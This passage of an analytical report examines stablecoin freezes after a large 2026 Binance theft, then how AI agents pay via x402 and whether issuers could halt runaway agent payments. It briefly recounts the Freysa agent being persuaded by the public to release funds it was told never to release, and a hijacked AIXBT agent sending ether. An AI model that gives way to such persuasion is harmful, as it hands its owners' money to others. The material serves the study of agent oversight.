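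The theft at the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 is the best case for measuring these effects, because the thieves took both freezable and unfreezable assets and several firms tallied what happened to those assets.

### The first four hours

The thieves emptied Binance's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains and took most of the money in about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Chowdhary reports that, according to Binance, the thieves used an employee's computer and the company's internal AI tool to reach two engineers. Binance also says its investigation does not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft by itself. The tracing firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis blame a North Korean group. North Korea's UN mission has denied involvement.

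Estimates of the loss range from $6.34 billion, by Binance, to $6.43 billion, by Elliptic, another tracing firm. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* puts it at $6.36 billion. Walker (2026) explains in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* that the firms valued the stolen coins differently.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | Money starts to leave Binance |
| 20:24 | The main transfer reaches the thieves' wallet |
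| 20:38 | The researcher Taylor Monahan contacts Tether |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
| 00:08 | A committee of the Arbitrum network takes about $30 million from the thieves |

Press accounts variously report that Tether acted in 37 minutes, that the issuers acted in under 30, and that the two large freezes took 40. These figures are consistent because they cover different freezes or start from different events. Tether's first freeze came 37 minutes after the main transfer and 23 minutes after Monahan's message, and Circle's came 40 minutes after the main transfer. The freeze delay should be counted from the first withdrawal, which makes it 56 minutes for Tether and 59 for Circle.

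The start time is less certain than the others. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) puts the first withdrawals at about 20:20, which would shorten both delays by 15 minutes.

Tether froze more addresses over the following hours, bringing the total frozen to about 1.77 billion USDT, but the thieves still controlled one of Binance's own wallets. *Binance’s $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) reports that they emptied it of new deposits six more times, the last at 23:56. At 22:26 World Liberty froze the USD1 in that wallet, even though the wallet belonged to the victim. This protected whatever USD1 was still there. Freezing the buyer's address would similarly protect a firm whose purchasing agent is stuck in a loop.

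It also partly explains why some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers, as Daodu (2026) notes in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*.

### Why the frozen totals differ

TRM put the total at $2.7 billion as of 00:30 UTC on 30 October, made up of $1.77 billion from Tether, about $825 million from Circle, $68 million from Ripple and World Liberty, and $30 million from Arbitrum. Chainalysis put it at about $2.8 billion.

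Binance's figure of about $3 billion combined the work of several partners and came from a snapshot taken nineteen hours after TRM's, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026). Binance's own report of 3 November gave a lower figure of $2.85 billion "frozen or intercepted", and Elliptic gave the same figure on 20 November. The $3 billion was therefore probably a provisional count that Binance later corrected.

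On 23 November, the Justice Department reported over $2.9 billion in assets frozen, seized or returned by any party, without a breakdown. Bureaucracy Times points out that one balance can pass through several of these stages. Circle may freeze it, a court may then restrain it, and prosecutors may later ask to forfeit it. The government's forfeiture case therefore does not add to the frozen total.

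The USDC figures are less consistent. Circle froze about $825 million on the first night, but the government is seeking $1.15 billion in USDC, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance Hack* (2026). Circle may have frozen the other $325 million later, on blockchains that TRM had not yet counted. Adding it to TRM's total gives about $3.0 billion, which matches Binance's snapshot but makes the later $2.85 billion look too low.

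The freezes stopped between 42 and 48 percent of the stolen value, depending on the count. Elliptic's 44 percent, reported in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), is a reasonable middle estimate.

### What the thieves took, asset by asset

The share is much higher for stablecoins alone. The amounts that Novaknown lists, mostly from TRM, give this rough breakdown:

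| Asset | Value taken | Frozen or seized |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar tokens (USDT, USDC, RLUSD, USD1) | $3.40 billion | $2.66 billion |
| Bitcoin (18,270) | About $1.4 billion | None |
| Ether on Ethereum (about 278,000) | About $650 million | None |
| XRP, the native coin of the XRP Ledger (233 million) | $296 million | None |
| SOL, Solana's native coin (970,500) | About $90 million | None |
| Ether and ARB on Arbitrum | About $30 million | All |
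| Everything else | About $500 million | No amount given |

The ether figure is an estimate. TRM counted more than 420,000 ether in the thieves' hands. They had bought about 142,000 of that with stolen USDT, so they took roughly 278,000 directly. The last row is what remains of TRM's $6.36 billion after subtracting the other rows. It may include some frozen money, since the issuer First Digital also froze its dollar token, FDUSD.

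Issuers froze about 78 percent of the dollar tokens. Of the other $733 million, the thieves sold 325 million USDT and 48 million RLUSD before issuers could freeze them, and put 360 million USDT into lending pools. Tether could not freeze those pools without also locking up other depositors' money.

Some of the USDT in the pools may not have come from Binance. Chainalysis saw the thieves exchange TRX, the native coin of Tron, for stablecoins and deposit them in lending pools and similar programs, according to EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026). This was the reverse of displacement, because they were moving money into tokens that an issuer could freeze. If none of the 300 million USDT in the Tron pool came from Binance, the frozen share of the stolen stablecoins rises to 86 percent. If Circle eventually froze the full $1.15 billion in USDC, the share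 is 80 percent. Issuers therefore froze roughly four-fifths of the stolen stablecoins.

Faster freezes would have had a limited effect, because about 80 percent of the money that nobody froze had never been in a dollar token. If every issuer had frozen its tokens the moment they left Binance, the frozen share of the whole theft would have risen from 42 percent to about 54 percent.

Native coins can sometimes be taken back from thieves, as happened with the $30 million on Arbitrum. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council that can use emergency powers if nine members sign. Ethereum itself has no such council. According to Basis Desk, the council temporarily replaced the software that passes transactions to Arbitrum, and moved 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB (Arbitrum's voting token) out of the thieves' address without their key.

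Other networks of this kind might be able to do the same. The tracking site L2BEAT found that 79 of 83 such networks give users no time to withdraw before a change to the network's software takes effect. The crypto research regulation lab objects to calling the council's action a freeze, because the council used control over a whole network, whereas Tether and Circle each used control over one token. A network's council can reach every asset on it, so a mistake or a stolen key could also do more harm.

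### What the thieves paid to leave USDT

Before the first freeze, the thieves collected about $500 million in stablecoins to exchange for ether. Chainalysis reports that in nearly 20 minutes they exchanged $325 million of it for ether worth $285 million. Ten minutes later they sent the remaining $175 million to other addresses, where issuers froze it.

They gave up $40 million, or 12 percent, by paying about $2,650 for each ether when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350. The crypto research regulation lab calls this the price of moving value beyond an issuer's ability to freeze it, but adds that urgency, the size of the trade and the risk of dealing with the seller also affected the discount. An ordinary holder selling $1,000 in USDT has none of these problems and would get close to the market price.

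The data firm Bitquery estimates that the thieves lost about $119 million across all their trades. Arbitrage traders collected $59.9 million of that, and block builders and validators collected $29.5 million. Wu and colleagues had predicted that block producers would profit when a holder races against a freeze. Block producers did profit here, but from badly priced trades rather than a bidding war over one place in a block.

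Professional trading firms bought much of the USDT within minutes of the theft. TRM argues that they could have detected its origin by screening addresses in real time. It is unclear whether the law required them to do so. If it did, these firms would be a second place to stop thieves from swapping USDT for other assets, and they could act before the issuer decided whether to freeze it.

If issuers had delayed their freezes, the thieves could have sold all $2.66 billion of the frozen tokens in under three hours at the pace of those 20 minutes, about $16 million a minute. That pace is an upper limit, because larger sales would have fetched worse prices and might have run out of buyers. But in the Drift theft in April, according to ZachXBT, Circle had six hours to act, more than twice as long.

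### Where the rest went

Walker reports that, according to an Elliptic update, none of the 18,270 stolen bitcoin had moved by 20 November. But the thieves had converted other stolen assets into bitcoin. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that by 7 November Elliptic had traced about $175 million of the stolen funds into roughly 2,300 bitcoin.

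The thieves began moving the ether on a large scale in mid-November. EconoTimes' *Lookonchain Flags 74,880 Ether (ETH) Move Within Binance Hacker-Linked Holdings* (2026) puts the ether linked to the theft at 602,402 as of 17 November, worth about $1.09 billion. That is over 40 percent more ether than TRM counted on the first night. The thieves may have bought more with other stolen assets, or Lookonchain, the source of the figure, may have attributed more addresses to them. From 17 to 20 November, the thieves moved about 488,000 ether, mostly to new addresses, and converted about 39,000 into bitcoin.

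On 26 November about $1.9 billion in bitcoin and ether remained unfrozen and $2.6 billion in stablecoins was frozen, according to Whale Alert's *Attacker linked to October Binance hack moves $35.52 million in ETH* (2026). Four weeks earlier, TRM's figure for the unfrozen bitcoin and ether was $2.4 billion. Ether lost about a quarter of its price between the theft and 20 November, and bitcoin fell too, so the fall of about a fifth in the value of the unfrozen assets does not mean that anyone recovered $500 million.

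The thieves spent $325 million in USDT on ether that was worth $285 million that night and about $215 million three weeks later, a third less than they had paid. It was still a good trade for them, since the USDT would have been worth nothing to them once Tether froze it.

Stolen bitcoin and ether may be hard to spend even though no issuer can freeze them. Elliptic found few signs that the thieves had turned the money into usable cash. Exchanges can refuse deposits from the thieves' known addresses, and on 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, covering about 26,000 addresses. The order cannot make the Bitcoin network reject a payment, but it could bind a company or person within the court's jurisdiction who handles the coins.

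As far as outsiders can tell, little of the frozen money has gone back to Binance. The investigator SomaXBT estimates that $32 million, about 0.5 percent of the loss, has been recovered. That sum is the money on Arbitrum, which stays locked until the network's token holders vote on it. Binance said that by 13 November it had replaced all the affected assets from its own money and insurance funds, so its customers did not have to wait for the outcome. A smaller victim without such funds would depend much more on forfeiture or reissue.

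### Bybit, where there was almost nothing to freeze

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea within a week. According to Novaknown, almost all of it was ether. Companies froze about $43 million, or 3 percent, and more than $1 billion later became untraceable.

Novaknown attributes the difference from Binance to the assets and says "the response this time was not the difference". The numbers support the first claim. Excluding dollar tokens, the Binance theft came to about $2.96 billion, and the only listed recovery from that amount is the $30 million on Arbitrum, or 1 percent, a lower share than at Bybit. If the Binance thieves had found only ether and other assets without an issuer, the same people responding at the same speed would probably have frozen very little.

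The second half goes too far. Stablecoins gave the issuers something to freeze, but the thieves were selling them at $16 million a minute. If Tether and Circle had waited for a court order, the frozen share could have been much closer to Bybit's. The mix of assets in the Binance theft meant that at most about 54 percent could be frozen, and the speed of the response determined how much of that was.

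Two thefts are a small sample, and the same group is the main suspect in both. A thief who can choose which wallets to empty first now has a good reason to start with the native coins.

### Do criminals avoid freezable tokens?

Freezes have not driven criminals away from stablecoins in general. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) cites a TRM figure that stablecoins carried over 84 percent of verified cryptocurrency fraud by value in 2025. Fraudsters may have little choice, since they have to take whatever their victims can easily buy and send. But they could exchange the money for other assets afterward, and many evidently keep it in dollar stablecoins for a while.

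Griffin and colleagues (2025) traced illicit money on blockchains to study what happened after sanctions and freezes. According to Juvinski and colleagues' summary of the results, enforcement reduced the illicit use of mixers, but criminals moved to other services and sent money through more addresses. Stablecoins became the preferred means of laundering money and evading sanctions, especially after the action against mixers. Sanctions had made mixers a worse option, so some of the displaced activity moved to tokens with an issuer.

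Griffin and colleagues also find that freezes make illicit payments more expensive and easier to trace. This helps less than stopping the payments, but it applies even to money that escapes a freeze. The Binance thieves' 12 percent loss is an extreme example of the added cost.

Their figure for frozen USDC in 2025, more than $1 billion, is hard to accept because it is at least eight times what AMLBot and Serov counted. USDC that Circle froze on other blockchains is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Their figure for frozen USDT, over $4 billion, is much closer to Tether's own.

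### What an ordinary holder could use instead

Someone who has done nothing wrong may still worry about a mistaken freeze like the one Conduit alleges. Ether and bitcoin are the obvious substitutes because they are easy to buy and no issuer can freeze them. Their main drawback is that their prices fluctuate. A person who moved $10,000 from USDT into ether on the night of the Binance theft had about $7,600 three weeks later. In a different month she might have gained as much, but if she pays her rent or suppliers in dollars, she probably doesn't want that risk.

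The risk she would avoid is small on average. Juvinski and colleagues found almost 55 million addresses that had used USDT or USDC on Ethereum between November 2017 and August 2025. Over almost the same period, Wu and colleagues counted 2,759 frozen addresses on Ethereum, or about one in 20,000. If every address faced the same risk, it would be worth paying about 50 cents to protect $10,000. But the risk differs greatly between addresses, because many of the 55 million were barely used, while a payment company with thousands of customers is far more likely to come into contact with suspicious money.

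Keeping the ether on an exchange removes much of the protection. After the theft, Binance stopped customers from withdrawing their coins, whether or not those coins had an issuer. Withdrawals of XRP and SOL were still paused the next day.

A stablecoin run by a protocol, such as DAI, avoids most of the price risk, but its collateral can include the tokens its users are trying to avoid. When USDC fell below one dollar in March 2023, DAI fell too, because a large part of its collateral was USDC. If Circle froze a contract holding such collateral, DAI holders could still pay one another, but less usable collateral would back their tokens.

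Some projects go further and promise a dollar token that nobody can freeze. Liquity launched LUSD in 2021, using contracts that nobody can change and accepting only ether as collateral. This removes both the issuer and the indirect exposure to Circle, but nobody can fix a fault in the code or restore stolen tokens. Users also have to lock up ether worth more than the LUSD they receive, which limits the supply.

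Moving stolen funds into a smaller company's token doesn't protect them from a freeze. Ripple, World Liberty and First Digital all froze their tokens on the night of the Binance theft.

USDT is also more liquid, meaning people can more easily buy or sell a large amount without moving the price. All the DAI in existence is worth only about a third more than the dollar tokens stolen from Binance in one evening. USDT and USDC together moved over $10 trillion in 2025, more than bitcoin and ether combined, according to Juvinski and colleagues. Merchants and employees are more likely to accept a token that others already accept, which gives more people a reason to hold it.

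There is little sign that holders are rushing out of freezable stablecoins. On 5 November, a week after the largest freezes on record, USDT traded at $0.9987 and USDC at $1.00, according to Basis Desk. A rush to sell should have pushed prices lower, although large traders who can redeem tokens with the issuer would have limited the drop. The combined share of USDT and USDC was also slightly higher in late November than in June, though the two estimates come from different data services.

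Supply figures can't show whether fear of freezes pushes holders from stablecoins into other assets, because selling USDT for ether only moves the USDT to a new owner. The supply of dollar tokens fell by almost $15 billion in the four weeks after the theft. Fear of freezes may explain some of that, but ether and bitcoin prices were also falling, so it looks more like people were taking money out of cryptocurrency altogether.

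The holders with the strongest reason to switch to assets that can't be frozen may be the least able to do so. A company like Conduit uses stablecoins because its customers want dollars at both ends of a payment. If it kept its working balance in LUSD or ether, it would have to buy USDT or USDC each time a customer asked for them, and Tether or Circle could still freeze the payment then.

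## How AI agents pay each other and who can stop a payment

AI agents that pay on a blockchain pay almost entirely in USDC, so its issuer, Circle, could in principle freeze nearly all of the money they use. Most of these agents pay through x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025 and later developed with the internet company Cloudflare. It is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, engineers set that code aside in 1997 for a kind of online payment that never caught on.

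### One x402 payment, step by step

Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier example buys one $10 market report in USDC on Base.

1. The agent requests the report from the seller's server, much as a browser requests a web page.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and lists the ways to pay, each with a token, a blockchain, an amount and the seller's address.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to move $10 from its address to the seller's. The agent then repeats its request with the authorization attached. A one-time number prevents anyone from using the authorization twice.
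4. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks the payment.
5. The facilitator submits the authorization to the USDC contract and pays the network fee, so the agent needs no ether. The contract moves the $10.
6. The server sends the report.

The USDC contract makes the binding blacklist check in step 5, but a payment to or from a frozen address should already fail in step 4, before the facilitator has spent anything. According to *Exact Scheme*, part of the x402 specification, the facilitator verifies details such as the signature, the payer's balance and the time limits, then simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. The simulation runs the contract's own code, which includes the blacklist check.

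Circle could also freeze an address between the first check and settlement. The transfer would then fail, and a seller who had delivered right after the check would lose $10. Airre and Lijour's *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents* lists this gap between request and settlement among the protocol's limits. The gap is usually short because authorizations expire. An example in Avalanche's developer documentation, for a one-cent payment, is valid for 65 seconds. Unlike an allowance, an authorization that short would expire during almost any freeze.

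Circle can look up a payment's payer, seller, amount and time on the blockchain, but not what the agent asked for or received. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer that a holder authorized by signature. Circle could narrow its search for x402 payments by looking for the addresses of known facilitators, which is how researchers count these payments.

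### Payments the issuer learns of late or never

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo launched in March 2026, has no separate facilitator between buyer and seller. It can also settle in ordinary money, in which case no stablecoin moves and Circle has nothing to freeze. The protocol settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa.

Some x402 sellers let a buyer pay for several purchases at once, and Cloudflare has proposed a deferred version in which the agent commits to a payment at purchase and settles it later, according to PolicyLayer's *What is the x402 Exact Payment Scheme?*. Under deferred settlement, the agent could order all 500 reports before any money moved on the blockchain. Circle would then see one $5,000 transfer, with no sign of a loop. A freeze before settlement would save the buyer's money, but the seller would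 already have delivered the reports.

Agents can also pay in other tokens. Airre and Lijour write that early versions of x402 excluded USDT and DAI because those tokens lack the kind of signed authorization it required, but that newer versions support other methods. Francis (2026) reports in *x402 Protocol Fuels 1.4M AI Agent Transactions on Ripple XRPL* that merchants on the XRP Ledger had received 4,463 XRP through x402 by July. That is only about $5,700 at XRP's price in late October, but no issuer can freeze XRP because it is the ledger's native coin. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* that the network was handling 8 million x402 payments a month by October, though some of those may have been in tokens other than XRP.

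### How much agents pay, and how much of it is real

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in x402 payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, 99.6 percent of it in USDC. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Base in more detail. Broader counts are higher, both in Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026), which uses data from the analytics firm Artemis, and in a Keyrock report cited by OpenZeppelin (2026).

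| Count | Period | Payments | Value | Average | Artificial or suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge: Base, Solana, Polygon | From May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents | About half of the value |
| Ling and colleagues: Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents | At least 54% of the value |
| Sandmark: several blockchains | October 2025 to July 2026 | 215.6 million | $96.2 million | 45 cents | 38% of the value |
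| Keyrock, in OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents | Not given |

Most payments are smaller than these averages. More than 87 percent of payments on Base were under 10 cents, according to Chainalysis figures reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Visa says the average on both x402 and MPP is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give averages of about 14 and 22 cents.

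The number of payments is a poor measure of trade because it is cheap to inflate. Facilitators pay the fees, and public rankings reward services with high counts. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments on Base for about $356,000 in fees. They sorted the payments by whether the money left a group of linked addresses:

- In 21 percent of payments, an address paid itself or the money went around a completely closed group. Ling and colleagues call these fictitious.
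- In another 64 percent, payer and seller belonged to the same group, but some money left it. A company's internal bookkeeping could look like this, so these payments are not necessarily fake.
- The remaining 15 percent reached someone outside any group they could identify.

Genuine trade on Base was therefore worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million over nine months. The lower figure includes only payments that clearly went from unconnected payers to advertised services.

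Even genuine payments may not come from AI agents, since an ordinary script can make them too. After removing suspect flows, Hodge estimates that agents made 0.6 to 7.5 percent (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million) of the remaining $25.6 million in payments. Hodge tests for varied prices averaging less than a dollar, and acknowledges that this may miss single-purpose agents. It would miss the purchasing agent, which always pays $10.

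### What has changed since March 2026

On 7 March, Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) described Circle and Stripe as building for "a world that doesn't exist yet". *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by the venture firm a16z crypto, compared a reported $24 million in payments over 30 days with $3 million found on the blockchain, or $1.6 million excluding wash trades, in which money cycles between wallets that one person controls. The inflated $24 million figure came from x402's website and had appeared in Bloomberg's report, according to MEXC's *a16z and Artemis question hype around AI agent payments* (2026). In July, OpenZeppelin was still citing $24 million for "a recent 30-day period".

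Sandmark reports a sharp rise since then, to $32.8 million in July, with only 2.4 percent flagged as artificial. But 89 percent of the July total was on Polygon, which had recorded nothing from March to May. Polygon was refunding facilitators' fees at the time, and it handled a nearly constant 224,000 to 248,000 payments a day. Sandmark thinks this steady rate looks like one large automated workflow.

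The surge is also hard to find in other counts. Hodge's total, published five weeks later, includes Polygon but is slightly below the $53.2 million that Ling and colleagues had already counted on Base and Solana by late June. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) cites a third-party figure of $1.24 million in facilitator volume for the 30 days to 12 October. Either the other counts leave out whoever was paying on Polygon, or they use a narrower definition of an agent payment.

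Monthly volume on Base was steadier, staying between $1.4 million and $2.2 million from March to July, and its July payments averaged about 20 cents. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that growth is likely to be exponential, but 78 percent of the Base payments in Ling and colleagues' data were made in November and December 2025.

The infrastructure for agent payments has grown faster than the trade itself. In July 2026 x402's foundation launched under the Linux Foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. Developers have also started giving agents money to spend right away. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

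### Who can stop a payment

Six parties can stop an agent's payment, starting with those closest to the agent:

| Who | Information available | How fast | How a payment can get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who funds the agent | The balance and past payments | Minutes to days, once they notice | The agent alone holds the key, or top-ups are automatic |
| The wallet's spending rules | Each payment before the agent signs | Immediately | The agent uses another wallet or an action the rules don't cover |
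| The facilitator | Payer, seller and amount before settlement | Seconds | The seller uses another facilitator, or none |
| The seller | The request and the payer's address | Immediately | The agent buys from someone else |
| The issuer | Transfers of its token on the blockchain | About an hour in the Binance theft, often much longer | The agent uses another address, another token or off-chain settlement |
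| The blockchain's operators | Transactions waiting for a block | Seconds to skip one, hours for emergency powers | The next validator includes it, or the agent uses another network |

#### The funder and the wallet's rules

The funder can limit the loss in advance by putting less money in the wallet. Hodge notes that nobody reviews a payment after the agent signs it and before the facilitator submits it. The funder can therefore react only to payments already made. About 90 percent of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. If such deposits are automatic, an agent stuck in a loop can keep paying after the first balance runs out.

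Spending rules are the best place to stop a loop because they apply before any money moves. With a limit of $100 a day, the purchasing agent would stop after ten reports, or about 20 seconds. The limit has to cover total spending, because a limit of $20 per payment would let all 500 payments through. Airre and Lijour define their limits over a period for this reason. They also want the AI model only to propose payments, with separate software checking each proposal against an invoice or price quote. That way, an attacker who tricked the model could not spend the money directly.

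Coinbase offers limits of this kind to its own customers. Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, lets people connect an AI agent to their account so that it can trade and pay "within limits you control", in Coinbase's words. The Defiant reports that the agent can use the customer's main balance or work in a separate portfolio. At launch, Coinbase promised more settings, including a maximum trade size, approved counterparties and spending caps, according to AlternativeTo's *Coinbase for Agents can manage trading, payments, and execute workflows*. In November it added controls that give customers more say over how their agents trade, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026).

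These limits protect against different mistakes. A maximum trade size would stop an agent from accidentally making one huge purchase, but not 500 small ones. A spending cap would stop both. A separate portfolio would stop neither, but it would limit the loss to what the customer had put in it.

Circle also provides wallets for agents, with limits on how much USDC and EURC, its euro token, an agent can move through Circle. Circle's *Custom policies* warns that a transfer limit does not restrict which contracts the agent calls, and advises customers to add a list of permitted contracts. Changing a limit requires a code sent by email, so an agent cannot raise the limit unless it can read that mailbox. Circle can therefore block a payment from these wallets immediately under the customer's own rules, without a court order or a freeze.

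#### The facilitator and the seller

A facilitator can refuse a payment in seconds, and some could check payers and sellers against sanctions lists. But facilitators never hold the money, and sellers don't have to use one, according to Cloudflare's documentation. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, and the largest handled 64 percent of payments. If that facilitator refused a payer, it would interrupt a lot of trade, at least until sellers switched.

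Facilitators can also slow payments by charging for them. The largest facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, and payments on Base fell by about 684,000 a day, the largest sustained drop in the data. Some operators were winding down their activity that month anyway, so the fee may explain only part of the fall. A small fee discourages payments worth a fraction of a cent but would hardly matter to an agent that spends $10 at a time.

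The seller could notice that one customer has ordered the same report twice in two seconds and decline the second order. It is also the only one of the six that can send the money back, but it has little reason to because it profits from the loop. Visa points out that when agents pay other agents in a chain, there is no established way to undo a payment that went wrong.

#### The issuer and the blockchain

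Circle alone would have trouble finding a loop and would probably depend on someone else to report the address. All the x402 payments in Hodge's count, which covers more than a year, add up to about 30 seconds of average USDC traffic in the third quarter of 2026. Hodge adds that agent payments are too small to trigger most value-based alerts and too numerous for most count-based ones.

One advantage of a freeze over a refusal by a seller or facilitator is that it blocks USDC payments from the frozen address to every seller on that blockchain, whichever facilitator they use.

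The operators of a blockchain have the least information about what a payment is for. A validator who leaves a payment out of a block usually delays it only until the next one. Emergency powers like those of Arbitrum's council can do more, but the council acted about four hours after the Binance theft began and would be unlikely to meet over a $5,000 payment loop.

### Payments that went wrong

Blockchain records don't reliably show how often agents overspend by accident, because payments from a faulty agent look the same as payments from a script doing what its owner wants. The largest known burst of pointless payments was probably deliberate. In November 2025, three wallets on Base paid themselves 27 million times in about two weeks, roughly 20 times a second. Facilitators relayed these payments and covered the fees, so the owner lost almost nothing.

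All three wallets stopped within two seconds of one another on 28 November. Ling and colleagues conclude that the operator switched them off, although a facilitator that cut off all three at once could leave much the same trace. They do not mention a freeze by Circle.

Agents have also sent money to the wrong people. In November 2024 the makers of Freysa, an agent instructed never to release its prize fund, invited the public to persuade it to release the money. Someone succeeded, and the agent paid out about $47,000 in ether. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and made it send about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000. Its maintainers replaced the keys and suspended access to the panel only after the money was gone. Neither case was a loop, since Freysa's payout was part of a game and AIXBT's was a theft. A limit on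 the wallet could have stopped either payment, but ether has no issuer that could have frozen it.

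## Could an issuer stop runaway payments between agents?

Circle could freeze nearly all the money that agents now spend. No one seems to have published a plan for using that power on agents that malfunction, but two works come close. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, argues that withdrawing financial access could act as a "kill switch" for agents that run on many machines and have no single off switch. Denton expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become points of control even in decentralized networks. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, suggest that platforms able to freeze funds could ask for evidence of human approval before an unusual payment goes through. Neither work specifies which addresses an issuer should freeze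 or how fast it would have to act.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes automatic brakes for markets in which agents trade with one another. A sudden rise in payments between agents would trigger a response, which could range from higher fees for the fastest agents to a pause of all nonessential activity. These brakes require someone to design and oversee the market. Agents that pay through x402 use open blockchains with no such overseer, so the closest substitute is the stablecoin issuer, which can act only on its own token.

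### The argument in six premises

An issuer could stop runaway payments if all of the following were true:

1. The agents pay in a token that the issuer can freeze.
2. The issuer can recognise that the payments are a failure.
3. It can act before the money is gone.
4. Its freezes reach enough of the addresses involved.
5. The agents do not switch to another asset.
6. The issuer has the authority to act and a reason to do so.

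Even if each premise were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time.

Suppose a company that sells purchasing software releases a faulty update. Two thousand agents run the software, each holding $50 in USDC, and each begins sending $0.05 to outside sellers twice a second. Together they lose $200 a second, so their $100,000 is gone in a little over eight minutes.

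### Finding the money and recognising the fault

Agents that buy things online mostly pay in a token that its issuer can freeze, but their money doesn't have to stay at separate addresses. *AgentBank* (2026) describes a smart-contract bank that lets owners set each agent's spending limits, pools its customers' assets, and settles payments between customers internally. If such a bank held USDC, Circle would see only deposits and withdrawals, and could stop one faulty agent only by freezing everyone's money. The bank's own spending limits would then have to stop runaway payments.

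Agents that trade cryptocurrency are also harder to cover. Freysa and AIXBT, for example, both lost ether.

Circle would have trouble noticing the 2,000 agents by the value of their payments, since $200 a second is only about one ten-thousandth of average USDC traffic. The number of payments would be much easier to notice, because the agents make 4,000 a second, several hundred times the average rate of x402 payments that Ling and colleagues recorded on Base. If the network could not process payments that fast, the money would drain more slowly.

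A successful new service could cause the same jump, so a jump alone doesn't show a fault. No outsider has fully explained the surge of payments on Polygon in July 2026, and Circle would have only minutes to decide whether a similar surge was a fault. AI monitors may not solve this. *StableEval Arena* (2026), a test of how well AI agents predict whether stablecoins will hold their price, warns that an agent can follow the required procedure and still miss rare events that affect payment safety. The test is about prices, so it is only indirect evidence about payment loops.

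Circle would probably recognise the failure too late on its own, but the software company knows what its agents are supposed to buy and could send Circle a list of their addresses to freeze. Circle would then only have to check that the request was genuine.

### Two thousand agents and a 37-minute freeze

In the Binance theft, Tether's first freeze came 37 minutes after the main transfer, which is fast for the industry. In the example, a freeze with the same delay would come almost 29 minutes after the agents ran out of money.

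The amount that a freeze saves depends on each agent's balance, its spending rate and the delay:

```
lost before the freeze = the smaller of: balance, or spending rate × delay
saved by the freeze    = balance − amount lost
```

Each agent spends $0.10 a second, so a freeze that takes 37 minutes to arrive saves money only if the agent started with more than $222. If the agent started with $50, the freeze has to arrive within eight minutes and 20 seconds. The table also includes a delay of 5.3 hours, the median approval gap in the outflows that Wu and colleagues counted. The top-up rows cover the first 24 hours and assume that nobody else stops the agents.

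| Starting balance per agent | Automatic top-ups | Freeze delay | Lost by all 2,000 agents | Saved by the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | None | 37 minutes | $100,000 | Nothing |
| $50 | None | 5 minutes | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| $500 | None | 37 minutes | $444,000 | $556,000 |
| $500 | None | 5.3 hours | $1 million | Nothing |
| $50 | $50 every hour | 37 minutes | $100,000 | $2.3 million |
| $50 | $50 every hour | 5.3 hours | $600,000 | $1.8 million |

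Top-ups make the largest difference. The freeze saves none of the first $100,000, but it stops the agents from spending the deposits that follow.

A careful owner keeps agents' balances small, so a freeze by the issuer can save little. Airre and Lijour describe the size of an agent's budget as a trade-off, because a small budget means constant requests for approval while a large one puts more money at risk. A freeze is therefore most useful to owners who gave their agents too much money or set up refills and stopped watching.

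The table counts money as lost once it reaches a seller. The owner may get some back if the seller still has the USDC and agrees to return it, or if a court orders the seller to return it.

### When the agents pay only each other

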